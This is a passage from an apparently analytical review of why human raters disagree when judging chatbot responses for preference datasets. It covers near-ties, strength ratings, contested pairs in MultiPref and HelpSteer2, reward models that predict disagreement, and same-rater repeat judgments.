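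In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as a judge. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters considered the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. In 41% of cases, they found the explanation reasonable but kept their own choice, possibly because the responses were close or because they gave more weight to something else. Some who were willing to change may have deferred to a confident explanation without being persuaded by it.

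Another of OpenAI's results helps to estimate how many pairs were pure ties. For pairs with enough judgments, Stiennon and colleagues replaced one rater's choice with the majority choice of three, and agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A majority vote helps when raters lean the same way but sometimes make mistakes. It doesn't help on a pure tie, because the majority of three coin tosses is still a coin toss. If researchers and raters choose alike, the expected gains are as follows:

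| Assumption about the pairs | One rater | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 51% are pure ties, with 95% agreement on the rest | 72% | 73% |
| 29% are pure ties, with 81% agreement on the rest | 72% | 76% |
| None are pure ties, and all have the same margin | 72% | 78% |

The observed 77% is close to the figures in the last two rows and well above the one in the first, so pure ties probably made up much less than half of these pairs. On many of the others, most raters must have favored one summary while a sizable minority chose the other. The gain from a majority vote doesn't show whether that minority wavered or firmly disagreed.

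### Gaps between models

Other studies sort response pairs by how much better one model is than the other overall. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, dropping ties raised agreement between raters from 63% to 81% on each conversation's first question and from 67% to 82% on the follow-up question. After correction for chance, the follow-up figures rose from about 0.51 to 0.64. The form asked raters to use the tie button sparingly, so some of the remaining 18 to 19% disagreement may still come from near-ties.

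The same study found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. This comparison left out ties and measured agreement between GPT-4 and people, not among people.

Part of the increase follows from the models' win rates. If GPT-4 and the raters each prefer the same model's answer on 95% of questions, they must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if their exceptions never overlap. The 70% agreement on evenly matched models is more informative, because judges choosing at random would agree only 50% of the time. These models must therefore produce many pairs in which one answer is recognizably better.

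The researchers also tested GPT-4's consistency by showing it the same two answers in both orders. This test isolates the effect of closeness better because conflicting preferences can't explain a single judge's inconsistency. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 67.5% of the time when comparing answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, a close rival, 98.8% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and 65.0% of the time when both answers came from GPT-3.5. Its inconsistent verdicts mostly favored whichever answer came first. Order is irrelevant to quality, yet it affected GPT-4's choice when the answers were close, although people may not react in the same way.

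In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, people tended to vote for a tie more often when the margin between two models was smaller, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rates and margins. Conflict between firm preferences would not produce this pattern, because people with opposed preferences would each name a winner. The study calculated the margin only from votes that named a winner, so the correlation isn't an artifact of the calculation. But the margin accounts for only about a third of the variation in tie rates between pairs of models.

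### A study that found no effect

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that experts and crowdworkers did not agree more often as the quality gap between models grew. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each response pair. Jha took each group's majority label (A, B or tie) for each pair and sorted the pairs into thirds by the quality gap between the two models. The two groups' labels differed on 48.1% of pairs in the third with the smallest gap, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third with the largest gap. Jha concludes that disagreement is not concentrated on hard cases.

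However, the gap between two models can differ from the margin between their responses to a particular prompt. A strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy question correctly, which gives the rater no reason to prefer either response. Two equally good models can produce responses of very different quality if one makes a serious mistake. If Jha included the roughly 29% of MultiPref's pairs in which both responses come from the same model, those pairs would fill most of the closest third, even though some have a clear winner.

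This can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's raters also compared responses from different chatbots, and they agreed more when the gap between the chatbots was larger. The gaps between models were smaller in MultiPref. Five of its six models had win rates within nine percentage points of one another, so even the third of comparisons with the widest gaps may contain few pairs in which one response is clearly better.

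The larger difficulty is how to label a group that splits. With two raters, a majority exists only if both give the same answer, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Jha tried several rules for these cases:

| Rule for a group that splits | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Label it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
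| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |

The three figures for the thirds average about 50%, which is close only to the figure for the last rule, so they probably depend on that rule. Jha found that it was also the only rule under which experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models differently, but dismissed that result as an artifact because MultiPref's labels favor B over A by 1.78 to 1. Suppose one expert chooses A, while the other expert and both crowdworkers choose B. The rule labels the experts' split as A, which counts as a disagreement between the groups even though three of the four raters chose B. Such apparent disagreements can occur at any gap between models and could hide a real trend.

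The first rule avoids the problem by keeping only the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous. The two groups named opposite winners on about 265 of these pairs (9.2%). On another 14.4%, one group called a tie and the other named a winner. Jha also compared MT-bench's authors with the raters they had recruited, and found a similar rate of opposite winners, 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

Experts and crowdworkers may want different things on those 265 pairs, but random choices could produce the same number. If all four raters choose at random, there is a one in eight chance that both experts will pick one response and both crowdworkers the other. About 2,100 pairs judged this way, a fifth of the dataset, would yield 265 cases. MultiPref's raters could also call a tie, so they would not choose at random on every near-tie, and it would take more than 2,100 near-ties to produce 265 cases.

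Regrouping each pair's four raters into two mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowdworker, would help show whether expertise matters. If the mixed teams named opposite winners just as often, expertise would not explain the disagreement. Jha does not report this comparison, so the 9.2% shows that two groups can each be unanimous and still contradict each other, but not that they have conflicting preferences.

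### Margins for individual pairs

Some recent studies estimate the margin for each pair from an AI judge's scores, which avoids the problems of sorting by model and of using raters' own votes. *ReFigBench* (2026) tested how well AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. People named a winner in 2,990 of 4,270 judgments, and the AI judge had scored the same submission higher in 72.4% of these. This share was higher when the gap between the judge's scores was larger. It was 65.1% on the closest matchups, which compared workflows within one pair of system configurations, and 75.3% on the rest. Like Meta's accuracy figures, these percentages measure how well a model predicts people's choices.

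*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) gives more direct evidence of near-ties. Two raters compared the same 350 pairs of images made by language models and could decline to pick the better image. They gave the same answer on 70.6% of pairs. Both tended to decline on pairs that AI judges had also scored as close, which suggests that the images were similar in quality. The researchers had selected most pairs to cover a range of score gaps, so the study shows that near-ties exist but not how common they are in ordinary preference data.

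A larger gap between two responses does not guarantee high agreement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. It reports that people were more consistent when the gap was large, but overall agreement was only 56.0%.

A small gap in quality does not guarantee that raters will be indifferent either. The raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* compared stories by capable models and agreed little, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070. Raters in an earlier study, which used the same criteria but included weaker models, told the stories apart more reliably. This looks like the near-tie pattern, but not all the raters behaved as if they were choosing at random. One chose the stories from models that reason before writing 70 to 80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose them only 36.7% of the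 time overall. Raters may fall back on their own tastes when no story is clearly better written. But the percentages suggest that each rater judged about 30 pairs, in which case the 36.7% could easily be due to chance.

### Strength ratings and circular explanations

Ratings of preference strength seem to be the most direct test, because raters report how much better one response is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five raters judged each response pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters had to pick a winner unless they considered both responses invalid.

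The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, removed the 10% of pairs on which these ratings were more than two points apart, and averaged the ratings for the rest. The scale had no zero, so ratings on opposite sides could be within two points of each other only if they were −1 and 1. When raters disagreed about which response was better in the remaining pairs, their preferences were therefore only slight. These are the pairs whose average rounded to zero, and they made up 22% of those remaining. Raters also disagreed about which response was better in every removed pair, but at least one of them had a stronger preference.

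By this count, raters split on about 30% of all pairs, and about two-thirds of the splits involved only slight preferences. This supports the near-tie explanation for a large part of the disagreement in this dataset. The count probably overstates that part, because the researchers first set aside the most distant ratings. If four raters answered −3, 1, 1 and 1, the researchers kept only the three 1s, so the strong objection wasn't counted.

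Wang and colleagues also found that raters preferred the second response more often than the first (41.6% versus 36.5% of pairs). Most of this gap came from slight preferences. Raters who see little difference between the responses may favor the one they read last, although the researchers note that better models may have written more of the second responses.

Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the researchers removed outlying ratings and widely split pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs with an average rating of zero. These figures can't show that raters agree more on clear pairs, because the researchers used disagreement to decide what to remove.

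An invented example shows the same circularity in averaged strength ratings:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Pair Y | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0.33 |

Both pairs have a small average margin. Pair X may be a near-tie, but two of pair Y's raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Disagreement, whatever its cause, pulls the average towards zero, so anyone who sorts pairs by average strength will find a lot of disagreement among those with small margins.

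*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by predicting the judgment of a rater it leaves out. The researchers took pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 with at least three raters, hid one rater's judgment, and kept the pair only if the other raters all preferred the same response. They then tested whether the hidden rater was more likely to agree when the others' preferences were stronger. The results supported using strength ratings as a guide to agreement. When the researchers instead checked the combined label against the ratings that had produced it, agreement was 100% at every strength above a tie. Any dataset would give that result, because the check compares the ratings with themselves.

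Stiennon and colleagues also used raters' confidence to predict agreement with someone else. They looked for the confidence level above which a rater's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. They set this threshold separately for each rater because one person's "fairly confident" may be another's "very confident", so a strength rating reflects the rater's habits as well as the responses.

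A rater's own strength rating is also weak evidence of why that rater disagreed with someone. A rater who disagrees with a colleague and marks the chosen response "slightly better" may have been judging a near-tie, but someone who skimmed the responses or had no settled view might give the same rating to a pair with an obvious winner. The choice and the rating come from the same act of judgment, so whatever distorted one may have distorted the other.

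A strength rating may still indicate how firmly the rater holds the choice. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they made the same choice in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and in 17 of the 29 where they had called one "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. Even a real difference would not distinguish near-ties from unsettled views, since raters can easily reverse their choice in either case. Strength ratings are more useful for ruling out near-ties. If two attentive raters each call a different response "much better", they disagree for some other reason.

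## How much disagreement remains once near-ties are set aside

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues excluded the mildest disagreements, based on how strong raters said their preferences were. Many disagreements remained, and they attributed most of these to differences in what individuals want. Their study is the most direct challenge to the near-tie view.

### The datasets and the filter

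Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets. One was MultiPref, in which four raters judged each pair and could report a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters in total, while Kaufmann and colleagues give 227.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the other dataset, which came from Nvidia. Three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each rater's score for one response from that rater's score for the other, and counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. They also restored the roughly 10% of pairs that Nvidia had removed because raters disagreed too much.

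The researchers then selected pairs on which raters chose different winners and at least one rater expressed more than a slight preference. We can call these contested pairs.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences for opposite responses | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Raters still disagree on a substantial share of pairs, although the paper may have swapped the 11% and 15% figures. In the test sets for its later experiments, raters significantly preferred opposite responses on 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%).

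Both kappas are low, and the 0.389 for HelpSteer2 is about half the 0.791 that Nvidia published. Nvidia's raters began with a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness scores. This rose to 0.706 after Nvidia clarified its guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three most similar ratings. It reached 0.791 after Nvidia dropped the most divided pairs, by which point about half of all the ratings had been excluded. The 0.389 is also lower because it apparently measures agreement on preferences, and a preference calculated from two scores contains the errors in both.

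### How many near-ties could pass the filter

The 39% is not a disagreement rate, because one dissenter among four raters is enough to make a pair contested. If each rater chose the favored response 84% of the time, two raters would disagree on 27% of pairs, but four raters would split on 50%. How often two of the four name opposite winners depends on the votes:

| Votes on a contested pair | Chance that two of the four raters name opposite winners |
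|---|---|
| Two for A, two for B | 67% |
| Three for A, one for B | 50% |
| Two for A, one for B, one tie | 33% |
| One for A, one for B, two ties | 17% |

MultiPref's contested pairs therefore imply that two raters name opposite winners on between 6.5% and 26% of all pairs. Other results are compatible with that range. Raters in the MT-bench study disagreed on 19% of comparisons in which neither called a tie, and Jha found opposite winners on 9.2% of the MultiPref pairs where experts and crowdworkers were each unanimous.

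The filter also admits pairs in which only some of the preferences are strong. A pair passes if three raters find A significantly better and the fourth finds B slightly better, or if one rater strongly prefers one response and another slightly prefers the other. Some near-ties will pass only because one of the four raters tends to choose strong ratings.

To estimate roughly how much near-ties could contribute, suppose that four raters are indifferent between two responses, choose at random, and mark one choice in five as significant. They will split on 88% of such pairs, and at least one rater will report a significant preference on 59%. About 52% of the pairs will meet both conditions and pass the filter, but only 10% will have significant preferences on both sides. If half of MultiPref's pairs were near-ties of this kind, they would account for about 26 of the 39 percentage points of contested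 pairs, and 5 of the 11 points of pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

This assumption is generous, since MultiPref's raters could call a tie and an indifferent rater has little reason to report a significant preference. Near-ties could still account for a good part of the 39%, but they are a poor explanation for the pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

The researchers inferred preferences in HelpSteer2 from separate scores for each response, so no rater directly reported a strong preference. A rater who thinks both responses deserve a 3 but gives one a 4 and the other a 2 will appear to have a significant preference. Nvidia also added two more raters when the first three gave widely different scores, so pairs already in dispute had more chances to count as contested.

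Nvidia later released direct choices between the same responses, which offer a partial check. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the overall preference for each pair and the difference in helpfulness scores. When two responses had the same score, however, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Equal scores can therefore hide a preference, and perhaps a disagreement. The comparison used combined judgments and left out the most divided pairs, so it doesn't show how well scores reflect one rater's preference on a contested pair.

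A filter based on preference strength can also remove real conflicts. Nvidia's guidelines for the direct choices told raters to answer "slightly better" when the difference was minor or "a matter of personal preference". Two people with lasting, opposite tastes who followed this instruction would both report slight preferences, and a filter like Zhang and colleagues' would drop the response pair. The share of contested pairs could therefore be higher or lower than the share with conflicting preferences.

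### Why raters split on the contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
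| Unclear prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | A long list of considerations or a brief answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or sections with headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
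| Refusal for safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic question | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | Two ways of rejecting a question's premise about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | Two wrong algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

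The researchers conclude that factors such as length, complexity and differing interpretations of unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' errors.

The coders agreed only moderately on why raters had disagreed. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement between two coders, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples were small, so a figure such as 38% could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

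A more serious problem is that the researchers assigned the causes themselves, by looking at how the responses differed, and the raters never confirmed them. The list of causes has a category for errors in the responses but none for errors by raters, such as skimming, misreading the prompt or choosing at random, so the coding can't show that rater errors were rare. For example, if a rater overlooked the last paragraph of a long response and picked the short one, a coder would reasonably record a disagreement about length.

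Almost any two responses differ in length or format. To show that these differences cause disagreement, the researchers would need to code pairs on which raters agreed and find the differences less often there. They do not report such a comparison.

Raters' own explanations provide a rough substitute. When Nvidia had raters choose directly between HelpSteer2's responses, it asked them to justify their choices. Wang and colleagues took one justification from each of 6,618 pairs, always from a rater whose choice matched the overall preference, and had an AI model classify them. Correctness or completeness came up in 61.4% of the justifications and length in 23.6%. On the contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues coded errors as a cause of disagreement in 24% and length in 44%.

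This contrast supports their account, because raters seem to agree when one response is more correct and to disagree when the responses differ in length. But the two classifications used different categories, and Nvidia told raters in its guidelines to put correctness ahead of clarity and brevity, so raters may have written the reasons they thought they were supposed to have.

If the coding is roughly right, the study is stronger evidence of conflicting preferences than of conflicting moral values. Length, format, complexity and aesthetic taste are mostly matters of style. Disagreements over refusals come closer to a conflict of values, but how often they occur depends heavily on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from Anthropic's data on harmful requests. HelpSteer2's came mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and it had no disagreements over safety.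 Even when raters disagree over two refusals, they may agree that the chatbot should decline and differ only about tone.

Unclear prompts belong in a separate group. Two raters who disagree about the database server may both want the chatbot to do what the user asked, and differ only over what the user meant. Asking the user one follow-up question would settle this without favoring either rater.

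A strong preference doesn't show that a rater would make the same choice again, and neither does a plausible cause for the disagreement. No rater judged the same pair twice, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that it takes such repeats to distinguish persistent disagreement from raters' own inconsistency. Each MultiPref rater judged about 200 pairs, enough to check whether the same people kept taking the same side, but Zhang and colleagues classified only the pairs, not the raters.

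### How reward models treat contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can tell a contested pair from one on which raters agree. They trained standard reward models on the majority's choice for each pair, and others on every rater's choice. For each test pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to its own preferred response, where 50% would mean that it scored the two responses equally. The averages were as follows:

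| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority choices | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority choices | HelpSteer2, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models favored one side of a contested pair about as strongly as they favored the winner of a pair that raters agreed on. A high probability can be correct for a contested pair. If raters split three to one, 75% is the right prediction for a rater drawn at random. But the models wrongly gave nearly the same probability when all raters agreed. Training on every choice made the models favor one side less strongly in both kinds of pair, so it did little to help distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

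The models were clearly more decisive on contested pairs than on pairs that most raters called ties, especially in MultiPref. If contested pairs were mostly near-ties, the models should have treated the two groups alike. The responses in contested pairs therefore probably differ in ways that a model can detect, perhaps in length or format, as the researchers' coding suggests.

In a standard reward model, the only sign of a contested pair is a small gap between the two scores. The researchers tested this sign using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method will rate a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

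The researchers' alternative model predicts an average score and a spread for each response. The difference between two responses' scores therefore has a range of possible values, which the model converts into the predicted share of raters giving each answer. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted shares match the actual ones.

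This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, compared with 0.458 for a standard model trained on majority choices. Another version, which predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both gains are about 0.16. The first model also predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard one (66.4% versus 66.3% on MultiPref). But with an AUROC of 0.615, it still ranks the two kinds of pair in the wrong order nearly four times in ten.

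### What is lost when a contested pair counts as a tie

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward model could reasonably score the two responses in a contested pair as equal. This would stop it from taking sides, but it would make the pair look like one that raters don't care about. Their model's thresholds can illustrate the difference. Suppose that the average difference between two responses is zero in both of these cases, but the standard deviation is 0.4 in one and 2 in the other:

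| Predicted answer | Near-tie (standard deviation 0.4) | Contested pair (standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 79% | 20% |
| Slight preference for either response | 21% | 35% |
| Significant preference for either response | Less than 1% | 45% |

Equal scores would be a fair summary of the near-tie, since a chatbot could give either response without disappointing anyone much. On the contested pair, whichever response the chatbot gave, more than a fifth of raters would find it significantly worse than the other. A developer who knew this could have the chatbot ask what the user wants, or decide openly which kind of response it should give.

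Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that choices alone are not enough to learn the spread of scores, because a model that doubles every average score and every spread predicts exactly the same choices. Zhang and colleagues' fixed thresholds for ties and slight preferences help set the scale, which may be why their model did better than an earlier one by Siththaranjan and colleagues that learned only from which response won.

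Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for each response, one recording whether it meets a low standard of quality and the other whether it meets a high one. Suppose the standards are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low standard and 16% put it above the high one, its average rating is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

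With these labels, reward models trained on MultiPref chose the designated winner on a standard benchmark 78 to 82% of the time, compared with 72 to 76% for standard models. But the labels came from AI judges and another reward model, so they add those systems' judgments of quality as well as information about spread. The improvement could come from either.

Developers also have a practical reason to discard contested pairs. When Wang and colleagues put the most divided pairs back into their training data, their reward model's score on the same benchmark fell from 93.7 to 92.7. But every pair in that benchmark has one designated winner, so recognizing that people disagree can't raise a model's score. Nvidia continued to exclude such pairs from its next dataset, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* explains that a wide split suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something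 important. Deleting the pair removes the evidence that could distinguish these two problems.

The same loss can affect how developers evaluate finished chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73% of its agreed ones. They also used their own model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI judge. In 21 of these, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred another response in five. A developer who deliberately chose caution or clarification for such prompts would see only a lower score.

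## Whether raters repeat their own choices

Nobody in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 judged the same response pair twice, so we can't tell whether raters who disagreed with each other would make the same choices again. A same-rater repeat tests this by showing a rater the pair again after a delay and asking for a new choice. Raters who find the two responses equal and raters who firmly prefer the less popular one both lower the agreement rate between people. On a repeat, those who find the responses equal will reverse their choice about half the time, because they choose at random each time, while those with a firm preference will choose the same response again.

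### Subtracting one disagreement rate from another

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* turns this idea into a formula. Take one response pair, and code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The product of two choices is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. If they differ with probability D, the average product is (1 − D) − D, or 1 − 2D. Therefore

D = (1 − average product) / 2

Let m be the average answer a rater would give if they judged the pair many times. It is +1 for a rater who always chooses A, 0 for one who chooses each response half the time, and 0.6 for one who chooses A 80% of the time. If a rater's two answers are independent of each other, their average product is m × m. For two raters drawn at random, the average product is the average of m multiplied by itself. This gives two disagreement rates:

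same-rater disagreement = (1 − average of m²) / 2

disagreement between raters = (1 − (average of m)²) / 2

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

(average of m² − (average of m)²) / 2

The expression in the outer brackets is the variance of m across raters. The gap between the two disagreement rates is therefore half the variance of raters' average answers. This gap is the persistent disagreement. (The paper uses that name for the variance itself, which is twice as large.) Here are some examples:

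| Raters' views of the pair | Disagreement between raters | Same-rater disagreement | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half choose it 20% of the time | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| 40% always choose A, 20% always choose B, 40% are indifferent | 48% | 20% | 28 points |
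| All choose A 84% of the time | 27% | 27% | 0 points |

In the fourth row, only the indifferent 40% of raters ever reverse a choice, and they do so half the time, so the overall reversal rate is 20%. The average of m is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so two different raters disagree (1 − 0.04) / 2 = 48% of the time. The 28-point difference between these rates comes from stable differences between raters.

The formula holds for each pair, so it also holds for averages over a dataset. With Stiennon and colleagues' 72% agreement rate, same-rater disagreement would be close to zero if raters hold firm views, and 28% if they all waver or if the data mix unanimous pairs with pure ties. A researcher would have to look at individual pairs to tell the last two cases apart, because reversals would occur on every pair if all raters waver but only on the ties if the data are a mixture.

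Estimating an average over a dataset doesn't require an enormous study. If both disagreement rates are near 27%, about 1,000 independent comparisons of each kind would be enough to estimate the gap between the rates to within four percentage points.

### What a tie option adds

Repeats alone cannot identify indifference. An indifferent rater reverses half the time, but so does a rater who sees a clear winner each time and keeps changing their mind, or one who has no view at all (what Ghafouri and colleagues call a non-attitude). A tie option shows how often raters see no winner, but *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that it does not show how much disagreement is persistent. A researcher who wants to measure both needs repeats and a tie option.

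The paper also calculates the exact ranges of persistent disagreement and ties that are consistent with a forced-choice result. If 70% of anonymous raters choose A, two of them disagree 42% of the time. Persistent disagreement could account for anywhere from 0 to 42 of those points, and anywhere from 0 to 60% of the answers could have been ties. If raters were then given a tie option and 60% of answers were ties, persistent disagreement could be at most 12 points.

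Persistent disagreement would reach 12 points if 40% of raters always preferred A and the other 60% were always indifferent, even though nobody would prefer B. It can therefore exist without conflicting preferences, because it also reflects the difference between raters who have a preference and raters who don't.

Classifying a single pair takes far more data than estimating an average. In the paper, a developer must decide whether to average out the disagreement on a pair, personalize the response or ask for more information. In simulations, a rule made this decision reliably using 512 ordinary choices per pair, at most 64 repeats and at most 64 answers with a tie option. Preference datasets usually have one to five raters per pair.

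These results depend on three assumptions. The rater's underlying view must stay the same between sessions, the first answer must not influence the second, and a rater who thinks neither response is better must be equally likely to choose either one. The paper tests its methods only on simulated data that satisfy these assumptions.

### Ten people, three days later

Few studies seem to have asked people to repeat a choice between two chatbot responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so on a small scale. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history, along with details about their lives. A language model answered each question twice, once with access to some of those details and once without. An AI system selected 15 of each person's 100 pairs, choosing those with large differences that the personal details could explain. Ten participants returned after three days and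 repeated 75 of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Chose the same side again | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57% to 77% |

The intervals are calculated as if the 75 comparisons were independent, but the comparisons came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even assuming independence, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be anywhere from 36 points in the expected direction to 6 points in the opposite direction.

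Participants could also answer "about the same", so the results depend on how the study counted ties. None of the 75 first-session answers was a tie, since 29 were slight preferences and 46 were strong ones. The study counted a repeat as consistent only if the participant preferred the same response in both sessions. A tie in the second session was therefore a miss, and the published counts do not separate these ties from reversals. If the second session had forced a choice, participants who saw a tie would still have picked their original response half the time. The reversal rate would then be between 16%, if all 24 misses were ties, and 32%, if none were.

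The tie option also lowers the consistency expected from chance. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main part of the study. Someone who called ties that often and otherwise tossed a coin would choose the original side again only 41% of the time, which is at the bottom of the interval for slight preferences. Slight preferences are probably more consistent than coin tosses, though the sample is too small to be sure.

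Ordinary preference data may be less stable than this, because participants did not repeat any pair they had first called a tie, and the selection step favored pairs with substantial differences. Even so, the researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use, and they built and tested their reward model only on clear preferences.

We can't tell from the study how much disagreement is persistent, because each participant judged responses to their own questions and no two people judged the same pair. OpenAI's raters disagreed with one another on about 27% of pairs, but subtracting the study's 32% from that gives minus five points, which is impossible for a variance. The two rates can't be combined this way because they come from different tasks with different answer formats.

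### Other repeated judgments

Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment with two answer formats comes closer to supplying both rates. Two people disagreed 19% of the time, and one person's answers differed between formats 12% of the time, a gap of seven points. The gap shrinks to about four points if a coin toss replaces the tie wherever only one of the two answers was a tie. Both figures probably understate persistent disagreement, since the change of format could have caused some of the changes in a person's answers.

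Qiu and colleagues studied how similar different models' responses are. They showed raters response pairs again after a delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Raters were evidently paying attention, since they gave identical responses the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments. But they were rating similarity, which may be easier to judge consistently than quality. On a preference scale, a one-point change could also turn a slight preference into a tie, or the reverse.

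### Why people may repeat an answer they don't believe in

A rater may repeat a choice because they remember it. Suppose everyone is indifferent about a pair, but raters remember their first answer half the time and repeat it. They will then reverse only 25% of their choices instead of 50%. Different raters still disagree 50% of the time, so the formula gives 25 points of persistent disagreement even though nobody has a preference.

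In Wu's experiment, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps, even though they had chosen only moments earlier. That suggests memory would have little effect after several days. However, some participants who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had retained something. Seeing both responses side by side might also remind raters of a choice they would not recall from seeing only one.

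Making a choice can also create a preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which experimenters swapped people's choices between faces, and people carried the false choice into later decisions. A longer delay reduces the effect of memory, but it also gives people more time to change their minds for good reasons, which the formula counts as inconsistency.

Raters can repeat their choices as consistently out of habit as out of preference. A rater who always picks the response on the left will repeat every choice if the responses keep their positions, and reverse every choice if they swap places. Randomizing the order each time makes this rater look indifferent, which is more accurate. A rater who always picks the longer response is harder to detect, because changing the order doesn't change which response is longer. This rater may prefer longer answers, as some people do, or may choose them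 to save effort.

A rater who misreads the guidelines can also repeat their choices, because they can misread them the same way each time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* notes that persistent disagreement can come from different evaluation rubrics or interpretations of the task, as well as from different values. Repeated ratings identify disagreement that will not average out, but not the reason for it.

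Developers may also be tempted to use consistency as a measure of diligence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose giving raters some pairs twice, because this can expose careless work without anyone having to know the right answer. In their model, a careless rater answers by tossing a coin. If a rater with firm preferences judges a share η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest, same-rater disagreement is

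(1 − η²) / 2

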